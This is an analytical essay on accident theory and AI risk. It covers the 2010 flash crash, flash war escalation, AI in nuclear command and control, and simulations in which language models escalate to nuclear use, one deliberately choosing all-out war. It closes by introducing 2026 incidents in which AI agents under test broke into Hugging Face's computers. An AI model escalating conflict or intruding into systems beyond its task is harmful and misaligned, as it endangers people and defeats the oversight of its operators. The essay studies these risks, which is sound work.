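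By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and outstanding buy orders had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their morning level. The E-mini's final drop was too fast for anyone to follow. It fell 12.75 points in about half a second, according to Senate testimony by Duffy (2010) for CME Group, which runs the exchange. CME Group told the SEC that the last six points of the drop took five milliseconds and were caused by stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level.

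At that moment the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds to give buyers time to return. The contract reopened at 1,056.75 and rose to 1,097 within three minutes.

The pause did not stop trading in shares, and some kept falling. Shares of Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 a minute later. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled those trades.

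### What caused it

Kirilenko and his co-authors conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. In calm markets, fast programs often take the last contracts available at the current price just before it moves, so the price moves a few milliseconds sooner. On 6 May they did this as prices fell, while also selling their own holdings. Such trading is costly for slower firms that normally stand ready to buy, which gives them a reason to hold back. The team could not measure that cost directly because the CFTC had closed academic access to the data. Their agreement with the regulators is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because the official account drew partly on an early draft of their paper.

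In 2015 the US government blamed the crash partly on Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. Prosecutors charged him with "spoofing", placing large orders he never meant to carry out in order to move the price. The CFTC's head of enforcement called his conduct "at least significantly responsible" for an imbalance of orders that helped cause the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing, according to his lawyers at Dechert (2020). He had already spent four months in a London jail, and the judge added a year of home detention after prosecutors praised his cooperation. His plea does not establish that he caused the crash, and Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that his trades "may have contributed" to it.

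Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, a different paper with the same main title, think it highly unlikely that he did. They examined E-mini orders millisecond by millisecond, including those that never led to a trade. Sell orders piled up in the hour before the crash, as the government alleged, but at prices far from the market price, and imbalances at such prices had almost no relation to later price movements. A large, clumsy sale in a nervous market was enough to explain the fall. They also compared the day with 9 August 2011, when the exchange handled its highest message traffic up to then and E-mini prices followed a similar path, but without a sudden plunge. Stress and heavy traffic were therefore not enough to produce a crash.

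The sale alone may not have been sufficient either. If the program had sold 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause and finished within 20 minutes, it sold the other 40,000 while prices were recovering. Whether prices fell or rose during the sale depended on whether anyone was willing to buy.

The five-second pause may not be what ended the crash. Aldrich and his colleagues found that reports of trades in a fund tracking the S&P 500 started arriving late at about the time the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system started to label those trades as late, and the recovery began immediately afterward. Traders may have withdrawn because they distrusted the data and returned once they could see which prices were old. The delay may also have been only a result of heavy trading, and the researchers call this part of their work preliminary.

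Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash*, suggest another mechanism. Normally, when the E-mini is cheaper than the matching shares, traders buy the E-mini and sell the shares, which spreads a big sale across many markets. If this trading broke down, Waddell & Reed was selling only to buyers in the E-mini market. Menkveld and Yueshen describe their evidence as suggestive, and Yueshen later wrote in INSEAD Knowledge that the true cause is still not understood.

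Much of the crash resembles a normal accident. No part needed to break, several programs interacted in a way their owners had not planned, and the last stage took milliseconds. But a program that sells without regard to price is also a badly chosen tool, and someone could have foreseen trouble from it. Investigators of Three Mile Island could reconstruct the path from the stuck valve to the damaged core, but the trading firms' programs remain private, so nobody can rule out that some were reacting to orders like Sarao's. The crash is good evidence that fast programs can make a fall in prices worse, but weaker evidence for any particular chain of interactions.

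Menkveld and Yueshen's explanation also complicates the simple view that looser coupling is safer. They argue that the crash was severe because a link between markets failed. That link normally carried selling pressure to other buyers, which gave the E-mini market slack it lacked on its own.

### From flash crash to flash war

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* summarizes a common worry about military AI, that rival machines could escalate a clash before any officer understands it. For example, if two countries send armed drones into the same disputed waters, one drone might come too close, another might fire a warning shot, and a third might classify the shot as an attack. Scharre uses the 2010 crash as his main model for this kind of escalation.

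He argues that trading firms hide their programs from competitors because a competitor who can predict a program can exploit it, and that armed forces have even stronger reasons for secrecy. Each side can test its own weapons against its guesses about the enemy, but nobody can test the two real systems together before they interact. The complexity comes from the rivalry and would exist even if each side's program were simple.

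A commander whose weapons wait for approval may lose to one whose weapons do not, so both have a reason to shorten the wait, which removes slack from the system. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warn that the need to fight "at machine speed" could raise the risk of unintended escalation. They distinguish accidental escalation, in which a state does something it did not intend, from inadvertent escalation, in which it acts deliberately but does not know that it is crossing the other side's red line. A flash war could start accidentally if a drone malfunctioned and fired, or inadvertently if a drone correctly followed an order to fire warning shots.

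A simple calculation shows how secrecy and speed combine. Suppose country A's machines respond to any attack with 90 percent of the force they detect, and country B's with 130 percent. A's engineers test their machines against copies of themselves. Each exchange multiplies the force by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so after 12 exchanges only 8 percent of the original remains, and the engineers conclude that exchanges die down on their own. Against B's machines, each exchange multiplies the force by 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17, so it grows more than sixfold after 12 exchanges and about 110-fold after 30.

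If an exchange takes ten seconds, thirty of them take five minutes. If people approve each reply and an exchange takes an hour, the force used has only slightly more than doubled after five hours, and the two governments have had that time to talk. The rules for replying therefore determine whether the fighting grows, and fast machines with mild rules would not escalate. Speed determines how far the fighting grows before a person can stop it. To know its risk of a flash war, a country needs to know the enemy's rule, which the enemy is hiding, as well as the speed of the machines. Arguments about flash wars often concentrate on speed.

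### Accidents with an enemy

Scharre points out that everyone who runs a nuclear plant wants it to work safely, even if, like the reactors and tankers Perrow studied, it has careless owners and hurried crews. An enemy, by contrast, wants the other side's weapons to fail. Scharre adds several dangers to Perrow's account, including incomplete information, a faster pace, false data, and "behavioral hacking", in which an adversary exploits a machine's predictable responses.

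Perrow's theory applies more directly to interactions between rival machines when neither side wanted the outcome. If an enemy studies how a drone reacts and then tricks it into firing on its own side, the enemy anticipated the result, so it is an attack and not an accident in Perrow's sense. Similarly, the prosecutors' case against Sarao would make the crash partly the result of manipulation.

Rivalry also takes away remedies that Perrow relied on. The owner of a chemical plant can simplify it, publish what went wrong and warn other plants. Two hostile navies form a single system only while they confront each other, and nobody owns that system or has the authority to redesign it. Each side could reduce the complexity the other faces by making its own weapons more predictable, but as UNIDIR pointed out, commanders have reason not to.

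Perrow blamed production targets for much of the pressure to remove slack. In an arms race, that pressure can come from a reasonable fear of losing. A navy that slows its weapons when its rivals do not may lower its risk of accidents but become more exposed to attack, and its leaders cannot easily tell which change is larger.

### Where the comparison breaks down

In 2010, the exchange could pause all E-mini trading at once, so stopping put no trader at a disadvantage. War has "no arbiter to call 'time out'", as Scharre puts it, so each side can pause only its own weapons.

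Exchanges can also cancel trades, so an investor who sold Accenture shares for a cent could get them back. A navy cannot recover a sunken ship or its crew in this way. Even if neither side wanted the first loss, it gives the victim a new reason to fight.

Falling prices also tend to correct themselves, because people can make money by buying good shares that have become extremely cheap. The first side to stop fighting gets no equivalent reward, though fear of a larger war can restrain both sides and has probably mattered a great deal. Horowitz and his co-authors know of no accidental war, and write that accidents between countries have often raised tensions without leading to escalation.

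Traders have also had far more practice than navies. Since 2010 American regulators have extended "circuit breakers", which halt trading in a share when its price moves too fast. A handful of halts occur on an ordinary day, but there were more than 1,000 on one day in August 2015. The British pound had a flash crash in October 2016. Halts contain crashes but don't prevent them. Exchanges can adjust the rules after each crash, whereas two navies might get only one serious clash to learn from.

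Other differences make war look safer than markets. An order to sell crosses the country in milliseconds, but a drone boat has to sail to its target and eventually runs out of ammunition, so the growth in the calculation above could not continue for long. Distance gives military forces slack that traders do not have. The danger is greatest where forces are already close together or use weapons that arrive quickly, such as missiles or cyberattacks. Political leaders can also keep some weapons out of a confrontation, and most clashes would not become a war without their agreement.

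### RAND's wargame

No one has observed a flash war, so the evidence comes mainly from games. The most direct evidence is in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization. It describes a wargame about a conventional conflict in which the players commanded both crewed forces and autonomous systems, and could choose how much autonomy to allow.

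The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Players also changed the autonomy settings on purpose, to signal resolve and commitment. In Perrow's accidents, people usually lose slack without intending to, or give it up to save money. In the game, players could give it up as a threat, because a government that has handed machines the decision to fire cannot easily back down. The threat may deter an enemy who notices and understands it, but RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

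RAND calls the study exploratory and recommends more games with other scenarios. One game can show that a sequence of events is plausible, but not how likely it is. Showing that speed made the difference would require comparing similar games with fast and slow weapons. The organizers of any wargame also have to decide how the imaginary machines behave, and if they make the machines respond quickly and forcefully, the players will see escalation that reflects that choice.

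Another RAND study illustrates that last limit. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) rewrote the rules and combat statistics of a commercial tabletop game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles. They wanted to compare how the vehicles would perform in small battles, so the study provides little evidence about whether such battles would spread. More recent games replace the human players with AI, but League and Dawson (2026) acknowledge in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the source of escalation in these games is still unknown.

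The argument that a flash war could happen rests on a sound mechanism, a disputed financial example and a little experimental evidence. This is enough to justify precautions with few drawbacks, but not to estimate how great the danger is.

### Brakes without a referee

The proposed remedies try to supply some of what the exchange supplied in 2010. They work on different parts of the problem:

| Remedy | Effect on coupling | Effect on complexity |
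|---|---|---|
| **Human approval before retaliation** | Loosens it | Little |
| **A cap on the size of automatic replies** | Adds no time, but weakens each reply | Little |
| **Agreed rules for autonomous craft** | Loosens it if craft must keep their distance | Reduces it |
| **Hotlines** | Little | Reduces it, if each side believes the other |

Requiring human approval gives a whole confrontation the slack that Scharre wanted for a single weapon. A cap on replies can instead end the fighting without anyone intervening. If country A limits its replies to half the force it detects and country B replies with 1.3 times what it detects, each exchange multiplies the force by 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65, so the fighting dies down. The same cap would work against any enemy that replies with less than double. Perrow's chart does not show such damping separately, although it may matter as much as time.

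A country can adopt either limit without a treaty or knowledge of the enemy's programs, but there are military disadvantages. Ships, like Patriot batteries, may need automatic defenses against a heavy attack, so a sensible limit would let them shoot down incoming missiles but require approval to attack the ship or base that launched them. Leaders would also give up the threat that RAND's players found useful.

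Shared rules would make rival machines easier to predict when they meet. A precedent is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for warships and aircraft operating near each other. A version for autonomous craft might set minimum distances, signals that identify a craft as uncrewed, and maneuvers that count as a warning. Each side could see whether the other followed these rules. An agreement about the software itself would be much harder to check, because an operator can change a setting in seconds.

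Hotlines are the weakest of the four on their own. Scharre notes that Soviet officers could have called the Pentagon during the false alarm of 1983, but an American denial would have been almost useless as evidence, since a country that had attacked would deny it too. A caller is more believable when offering something the other side can verify, such as turning the remaining drones around. It also takes minutes to place a call, find the right official and translate the answer. In a clash between machines that respond within seconds, a hotline would help only if both sides had already programmed their weapons to wait.

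## AI in nuclear command and control

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. Proposals for AI in nuclear forces usually have it help people judge whether an attack is under way and advise leaders on how to respond, rather than fire weapons without human approval, as a flash war would require. AI could process raw satellite and radar data, combine them into an overall assessment, plan strikes, or suggest options during a crisis. It could also look for intruders in computer networks, reroute messages when a link fails, and predict which parts will soon wear out.

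### What outsiders know about current use

Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that much of the nuclear infrastructure has been automatic since the 1960s. One of his examples is Perimeter, a Cold War Soviet system. By most accounts, if Perimeter had detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would have passed launch authority to local commanders and fired rockets that broadcast the order. Historians disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. It did not use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples.

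American warning systems also use "semi-automated technologies" to detect and track possible launches (Agahi, 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). The United States is now modernizing its nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) systems, so it has to decide what AI should do in them.

It is much harder to establish where machine learning already operates. Herbert Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, wrote that the public did not know how any country used AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command. A year later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* claimed that AI was already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise, including intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. It cites similar uses in the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran, so the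 claim about nuclear forces is largely an inference. The inference is plausible because some of the same satellites and intelligence agencies serve both conventional and nuclear forces.

Governments have published more about what they will not do with AI, and Lin collects their main promises. The United States will keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. France has endorsed almost the same wording. Britain promises to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times.

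### The US-Chinese statement of November 2024

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the need for "human control, instead of AI, over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the Chinese account. This covers less than the American promise, which also applies to actions that inform the decision. A state could comply with the agreement and still let AI decide what counts as an attack, choose the targets and draft the recommendation.

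Lin describes an extreme case in which a fully automatic chain turns satellite data into a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader, who then decides. The leader controls the decision but knows nothing about the attack except what the machine has supplied. Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control", which also lack a fixed definition but at least prompt people to ask what the person is supposed to contribute.

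The statement also covers only two countries and provides no way to check compliance. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests extending it to all nuclear-armed states, or having each leader make a separate declaration. Lin doubts that anyone could verify a stricter agreement. A satellite can photograph a missile silo under construction, but an inspector can't tell what a computer does without seeing the code it is running, which the owner could easily disguise.

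The statement also does not cover conventional weapons that could start a nuclear crisis. Lin imagines an AI system authorized to attack satellites that guide the enemy's conventional weapons. If those satellites also served nuclear forces, the enemy might interpret the strike as the start of a nuclear attack, even though nuclear command used no AI.

Horowitz takes the agreement as evidence that the two governments share an interest in avoiding an inadvertent war. That is a fair reading, but the promise was easy to make because, as Lin observes, nobody had seriously proposed letting a computer decide to launch nuclear weapons. The Irregular Warfare Center is more skeptical about China, which it describes as building military AI capabilities while "declining to define the limits".

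### Where AI adds complexity, and where it might add slack

The effects of AI on complexity and coupling depend on the job it does:

| Use | Hidden interactions | Time for people to decide |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting worn parts** | Few, if staff inspect the parts | No effect |
| **Planning before a crisis** | Some, if planners cannot trace an error | No effect until someone uses the plan |
| **Processing sensor data** | Many, if one model serves several sensors | Could add minutes |
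| **Judging whether an attack is under way** | Many | Could add minutes, or remove the officers who need them |
| **Suggesting options in a crisis** | Some, through the choice of options | Probably less |
| **Cyber defense** | Many, if it can disconnect equipment | Less, if it acts without approval |
| **Rerouting messages** | Some | Could add minutes |

Predicting maintenance needs is close to what Lin calls a lower-risk use. Each prediction has low stakes, companies already use AI this way, and a technician has time to check whether the part is worn. Planning also allows months for review. However, an error that planners miss can remain in the plan until a crisis, when nobody has time to look for it. The loosely coupled work of planning then becomes part of a tightly coupled system.

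Automated cyber defense is a safeguard, but it could also allow a computer virus to cause a false nuclear warning. Suppose a program detects an intruder and isolates the infected computers within a second, as its designers intended. If those computers carry data from a warning radar, officers at headquarters lose the radar without knowing why. They might conclude that an attack had begun, as commanders could have done if the bomber near Thule had destroyed the base it was watching.

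Lin's example for warning assessment is the false alarm of November 1979. He thinks an AI system that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have judged the attack real, because a realistic simulation supplies all the data a real attack would produce. Someone had to look outside the data to realize that the alarm was false. But the outcome depends on which data the AI receives. A system that received only the output of NORAD's computers would have judged the attack real. One that also received the direct feeds from the satellites and radars, which showed no launches, would have had to resolve the contradiction, and its designers might or might not have prepared it for that.

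Training data are another difficulty. Horowitz points out that engineers would have to train a warning system on simulated nuclear attacks because no dataset of real ones exists. Chatham House adds that data from a crisis differ from data collected in peacetime. A system could therefore perform well for years and first fail in a crisis, when enemy forces are moving in ways it has never encountered.

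AI could nevertheless give people more time to assess a warning. On 3 June 1980, NORAD took 29 minutes to formally rule out an attack after false missiles first appeared on warning displays. A program that compared the displays with the sensor data might have identified the fault within seconds. Lin accepts that AI could help resolve conflicting signals faster.

But faster processing creates slack only if commanders leave the saved minutes free. Perrow found that technical fixes in shipping raised the pressure to produce, and something similar could happen here if governments that get assessments sooner also plan to respond sooner. Rivals' weapons may also use up the saved time. The Irregular Warfare Center argues that Russia's hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite weapons have already shortened the time between detecting a launch and having to respond.

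An AI system might be safer in nuclear command and control if it could only object to human decisions. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, suggests that nuclear treaties might one day use such systems as a check on human decisions to escalate, with no power to start or escalate a conflict themselves. In Perrow's terms, this would loosen the coupling, because it would add a delay before an order was carried out. It would also add a new way to fail, because a false objection during a real attack could stop retaliation. An enemy would therefore have a strong incentive to learn how to cause one. Governments that depend on deterrence would probably refuse a binding veto, but they might accept an objection that they could overrule.

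### Two sensors and one model

Satellites and radars are useful checks on each other because something that fools one will not normally fool the other. If the same AI model interprets the data from both, its errors can affect both readings.

Suppose each of two sensors raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the alarms are independent, both sensors raise one on the same day once in a million days (0.001 × 0.001), or about once in 2,700 years.

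Now suppose that a shared model causes 10 percent of each sensor's false alarms, and that its errors always affect both sensors at once. These shared errors occur on 0.1 × 0.001 of all days, or one day in 10,000. The remaining independent false alarms coincide on 0.0009 × 0.0009 of all days, which is too rare to matter. False agreement now occurs about once in 27 years, roughly a hundred times more often than before, although each sensor raises the same number of false alarms.

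A better model can also hide the problem. Suppose that the new software cuts each sensor's false alarms to one day in 10,000, and that shared errors still cause 10 percent of them:

| | False alarms from each sensor | False agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate processing** | 1 day in 1,000 | About once in 2,700 years |
| **Shared model** | 1 day in 1,000 | About once in 27 years |
| **Better shared model** | 1 day in 10,000 | About once in 270 years |

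False agreement, the error most likely to convince officers, would happen ten times as often in the last row as in the first. Officers who compared the two rows would still reasonably conclude that the system had improved, because each screen would show a tenth as many false alarms. A third sensor would help very little if the same model processed its data too.

Shared errors also make agreement between sensors weaker evidence of an attack. Assume that a real attack occurs on one day in 100,000 and that both sensors always detect it. With separate processing, a real attack is ten times as likely as a false agreement, so officers who see both alarms should probably believe them. With the original shared model, a false agreement is ten times as likely as a real attack, so they should probably disbelieve them. The screens look identical in both cases, so the officers would need to know how much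 of the processing the two sensors share. NORAD's officers lacked that kind of information in 1979.

These figures are invented, and a real system would have more checks. Counting by the day also overstates the danger of independent alarms, because two on the same day will usually be hours apart. Shared errors could appear in both sensors' output within the same minute, so the true difference may be greater than a hundredfold. A state could avoid most of this added risk by using separately developed models for the two sensors, or by keeping one channel free of AI.

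### Will experience make it safer?

Horowitz thinks optimists and pessimists may both be right, but at different times. People often expect too much of a new technology and stop looking for its errors, so automation bias is greatest early on. Later, people may distrust the technology even after it has become reliable, which he calls a "trust gap". With enough experience, their trust should come to match its performance.

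This is close to the high reliability school's view that organizations can learn. But they can also draw the wrong lessons from experience, as Patriot crews did from the system's apparent success in 1991.

Operators learn least from experience about the rarest errors. Suppose a government wanted to be 95 percent confident that false agreement between its sensors happened on fewer than one day in 10,000. If it relied only on the daily record, it would need about 30,000 consecutive days, or 82 years, without a false agreement. The software would change many times in that period, and each change would make the earlier record less relevant. Exercises can shorten the process by showing officers many simulated failures, but they cannot cover failures that nobody has thought to simulate.

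Horowitz also argues that a country has little reason to take risks with AI if it is confident its nuclear forces could survive an attack and retaliate, but may want faster warnings and fewer human delays if it lacks that confidence. Similarly, Lin argues that a government afraid of losing its silo-based missiles may plan to launch them on warning, before the enemy's weapons arrive, which makes a false warning much more dangerous. Submarines don't need to launch on warning because they are hard to find. But Lin warns that AI combined with better sensors might make them easier to find, which would weaken the confidence in retaliation that Horowitz describes.

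On this reasoning, the governments with the least slack have the strongest reasons to give up more of it. Perrow's theory suggests that they should do the opposite. Their choice may still be sensible if they fear a surprise attack more than an accident, and Perimeter illustrates how complicated that choice can be. It partly automated the decision to retaliate, but a Soviet leader who trusted it could have ignored a doubtful warning, since retaliation would follow even if the leadership died.

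### Calculating the risk, or reviewing the system

One proposal is to borrow probabilistic risk assessment from civil nuclear regulation. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, trace the steps each might lead to, estimate the probability of every step, and combine these into an overall accident probability for the plant. A government could do the same for NC3 and refuse to install an AI system that raised the chance of a mistaken launch above a fixed limit. This would demand more than a promise to keep a human in the loop, because officials would have to estimate how often the human would catch an error, and engineers would have to look for shared causes of failure like the one in the sensor example.

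Perrow's reasoning counts against this method because engineers can assign probabilities only to the paths they have listed, and a system accident follows a path that is missing from the list. Suppose analysts find ten ways a mistaken launch could happen and estimate the chance of each at one in 100 million a year. The total is one in 10 million a year, which might satisfy a regulator. If they have missed one path with a chance of one in 10,000 a year, the true risk is about a thousand times the official figure.

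Analysts in early 1980 could easily have missed how a faulty chip could cause the June false alarms, and more precise estimates for other causes of false alarms would not have helped.

Still, a thorough assessment might have included the path that led to Three Mile Island, since an engineer had already described it. The method is useful for finding weak points and comparing designs, but much less trustworthy as proof that a risk is below one in a million, particularly for an opaque machine learning system.

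In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for every country with nuclear weapons to conduct fail-safe reviews that consider AI. A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of whether nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. The organization argues that AI may invalidate three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central, and that engineers can adequately test the technology.

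Reviewers, like people estimating probabilities, can't examine interactions they haven't thought of. But they can recommend cutting a connection without foreseeing every accident. They could ask whether any model processes data from more than one sensor, whether an officer can see the raw data without relying on that model, and what happens if the model fails during an alert. An independent team would also have less reason than the system's operators to defend the existing design.

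The timing of reviews is a bigger problem. A review every few years suits equipment that stays the same for decades. Commercial firms drive most progress in AI, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that their engineers generally don't understand nuclear operations, while nuclear operators often don't understand advanced AI. If the armed forces update a model between reviews, they will be using a version that reviewers haven't approved. Requiring a new review after any major change to a model would address this, but it would slow repairs.

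### A false report about a Chinese ship

AI can also influence a nuclear crisis from outside NC3. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the American military during the war with Iran that spring. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program.

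Thorne summarizes the rest of their account in *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust*. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot to assess information about the ship, and the chatbot, using public and classified material, misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when an official looked more closely and found the error. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war".

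The story rests on anonymous sources, and that judgment may be exaggerated. Boarding a Chinese ship would have been a serious provocation, but several more decisions would have had to go wrong before a war. By Perrow's definitions, the case looks mostly like a component failure, since false intelligence might foreseeably lead to a misguided operation. The second use of AI gave a chatbot's guess the same format as a finding by professional analysts. Later readers therefore lost a clue that should have made them cautious, though they had time to discover the mistake because ships are slow.

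No promise of human control over nuclear weapons would have prevented this error, since people made every decision to act. Slovic and Lin (2026) build their argument on this kind of case in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*. They argue that existing AI could contribute to a nuclear war by giving fallible leaders more information than they can digest, some of it false or lacking context. This would require neither superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, nor any intention to do harm.

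They also argue that accurate information would not be enough, citing a survey experiment on "psychic numbing", the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the number of victims. Researchers asked nearly 3,000 American adults about an imaginary ground war with Iran that the United States could win. A nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner and prevent any further American troop deaths. The strike was supported by 31.6 percent of respondents who were told it would kill 100,000 civilians, and by 27.6 percent of a separate group who were told it would kill 2 million.

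The researchers then showed people both strikes together. Support for the strike that would kill 2 million people fell to 5.1 percent, but support for using one of the two rose to 40 percent because the larger strike made the smaller one look moderate.

This experiment is relevant to the use of AI to suggest options, although it involved no AI and surveyed members of the public rather than presidents with advisers. If a program offered a leader an extra nuclear option for completeness, that option might make a smaller nuclear strike more attractive, even if nobody expected the leader to choose the extra one. The program would have worked as intended, and its figures could all be correct. Perrow counted operators among the parts of a system, so this would be an unplanned interaction between parts, even though no equipment had failed.

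AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* says that AI is not going to start a nuclear war anytime soon, which it calls good news. Slovic and Lin disagree with it less than the titles suggest, since they also expect a human to give the order. The two sides still differ on how much AI would add to the dangers that leaders already create for themselves, and a survey that doesn't involve AI cannot settle that.

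### Language models in a simulated crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne of King's College London studied what language models do when they make the decisions themselves. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. Nine games had no announced deadline, and the other twelve had a final turn after which the result would stand.

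Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other side's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw these options in words, while Payne used a numerical scale to analyze the results.

He also added accidents. According to an appendix quoted in *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, any action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally moving one to three steps up the ladder. Only the side that had the accident learned that it was unintended.

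| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wins against other models** | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| **Used tactical nuclear weapons** | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| **Threatened strategic nuclear strikes** | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| **Reached all-out nuclear war** | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself, so the last row represents one case for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight concession options. The mildest action any model chose was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. Nuclear threats usually failed, with opponents de-escalating after only 25 percent of nuclear-level actions.

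GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games with and without a deadline. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 percent. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained under one time frame may become aggressive under another, so testers should vary the deadline as well as the scenario. This advice is useful even if the exact percentages mean little. He acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of other scenario details.

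The accident rule makes the most dramatic results hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out war. It chose a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in another, and the rule raised both to all-out war, the top of the escalation ladder. Payne explains this in his main text, but in several footnotes he writes that GPT-5.2 "chose" all-out war. He also treats Claude's record of never reaching that level as a learned limit. That record may partly have been luck, because Claude was often only a step or two below all-out war, and an accident could have taken it there.

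The games had 46 accidents in total, and 86 percent of the games had at least one. That share follows almost directly from the rule. If each nuclear-level action has a 10 percent chance of an accident, a game with 20 such actions has an 88 percent chance of at least one. Accidents in the games could only make matters worse, whereas real confusion might also delay or cancel an attack. The games also tended to reward aggression with victory, as noted in the LessWrong post.

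Payne's briefings may also have affected the results. He described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so when Gemini played that leader and called its unpredictability a tool, it was partly following its role. A human group playing by the same rules would have been a useful comparison. But Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

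Press reports made the findings sound worse by claiming that the models had used nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time. In Payne's main results, both sides sent nuclear signals, including alerts and posturing, in 95 percent of games. A Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *'AI가 주저없이 핵단추 눌렀다'는 보도보다 더 놀라운 것*, reports that the paper gives the same figure for games with at least one tactical nuclear strike. Either way, the figure represents 20 of 21 games that Payne had designed as nuclear crises, and only three ended in all-out war. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes other modeling of limited nuclear war in which stalemates, pauses and bargaining were the most common outcomes.

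The simulations are therefore weak evidence of how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike. They are better evidence that a model can reason fluently about deterrence and still not show restraint, and that its behavior in one kind of crisis does not reliably predict its behavior in another.

### Is a decision to escalate an accident?

Two of the three all-out wars in Payne's games, both GPT-5.2's, came about when a random fault changed an order that was already extreme. These are component failure accidents, because a single failure led to the damage along a path that Payne had written into the rules. A system accident could have developed if one side had suffered a fault, the other had mistaken it for a deliberate attack, and their replies had led to a war that neither wanted. The rules made this possible by hiding accidents from the opponent.

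In a game about the fear of a first strike, Gemini had deliberately chosen all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. The choice came from the model's assessment of the situation and its forecast of what the other side would do, rather than from a stray message or a broken part.

A normal accident requires several failures to interact in an unforeseen way. Gemini's choice could be called a design failure, since a government that installed such a model would presumably not have wanted it, but that would be the failure of a single component, and it is foreseeable that a decision to launch leads to nuclear war. If every unwelcome decision by a machine counted as a normal accident, the term would no longer distinguish Gemini's choice from the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003, where the operator did not know that he was about to fire.

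The usual remedies for a normal accident would also help less. Slack would still be valuable, because a person with an hour to review Gemini's recommendation could reject it. But simplifying the system would not remove the problem, because one model with accurate data and no hidden connections could make the same recommendation.

GPT-5.2 became more aggressive when it faced a deadline. The deadline gave a losing model a reason to escalate, since it would have no chance to recover later. Less time to think was not the cause, because the model went through the same steps in every turn with or without a deadline. More time within each turn would not have removed that reason to escalate.

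## The AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. OpenAI's test had no military purpose, but the attack is a good case for comparing Perrow's theory with a rival description, goal-directed failure. In a goal-directed failure, no part of the system has broken, but the system does harm by competently pursuing an objective its operators did not intend.

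The evidence is unusually direct because the models write out their reasoning as they work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include this reasoning. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's.

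### The attack on Hugging Face

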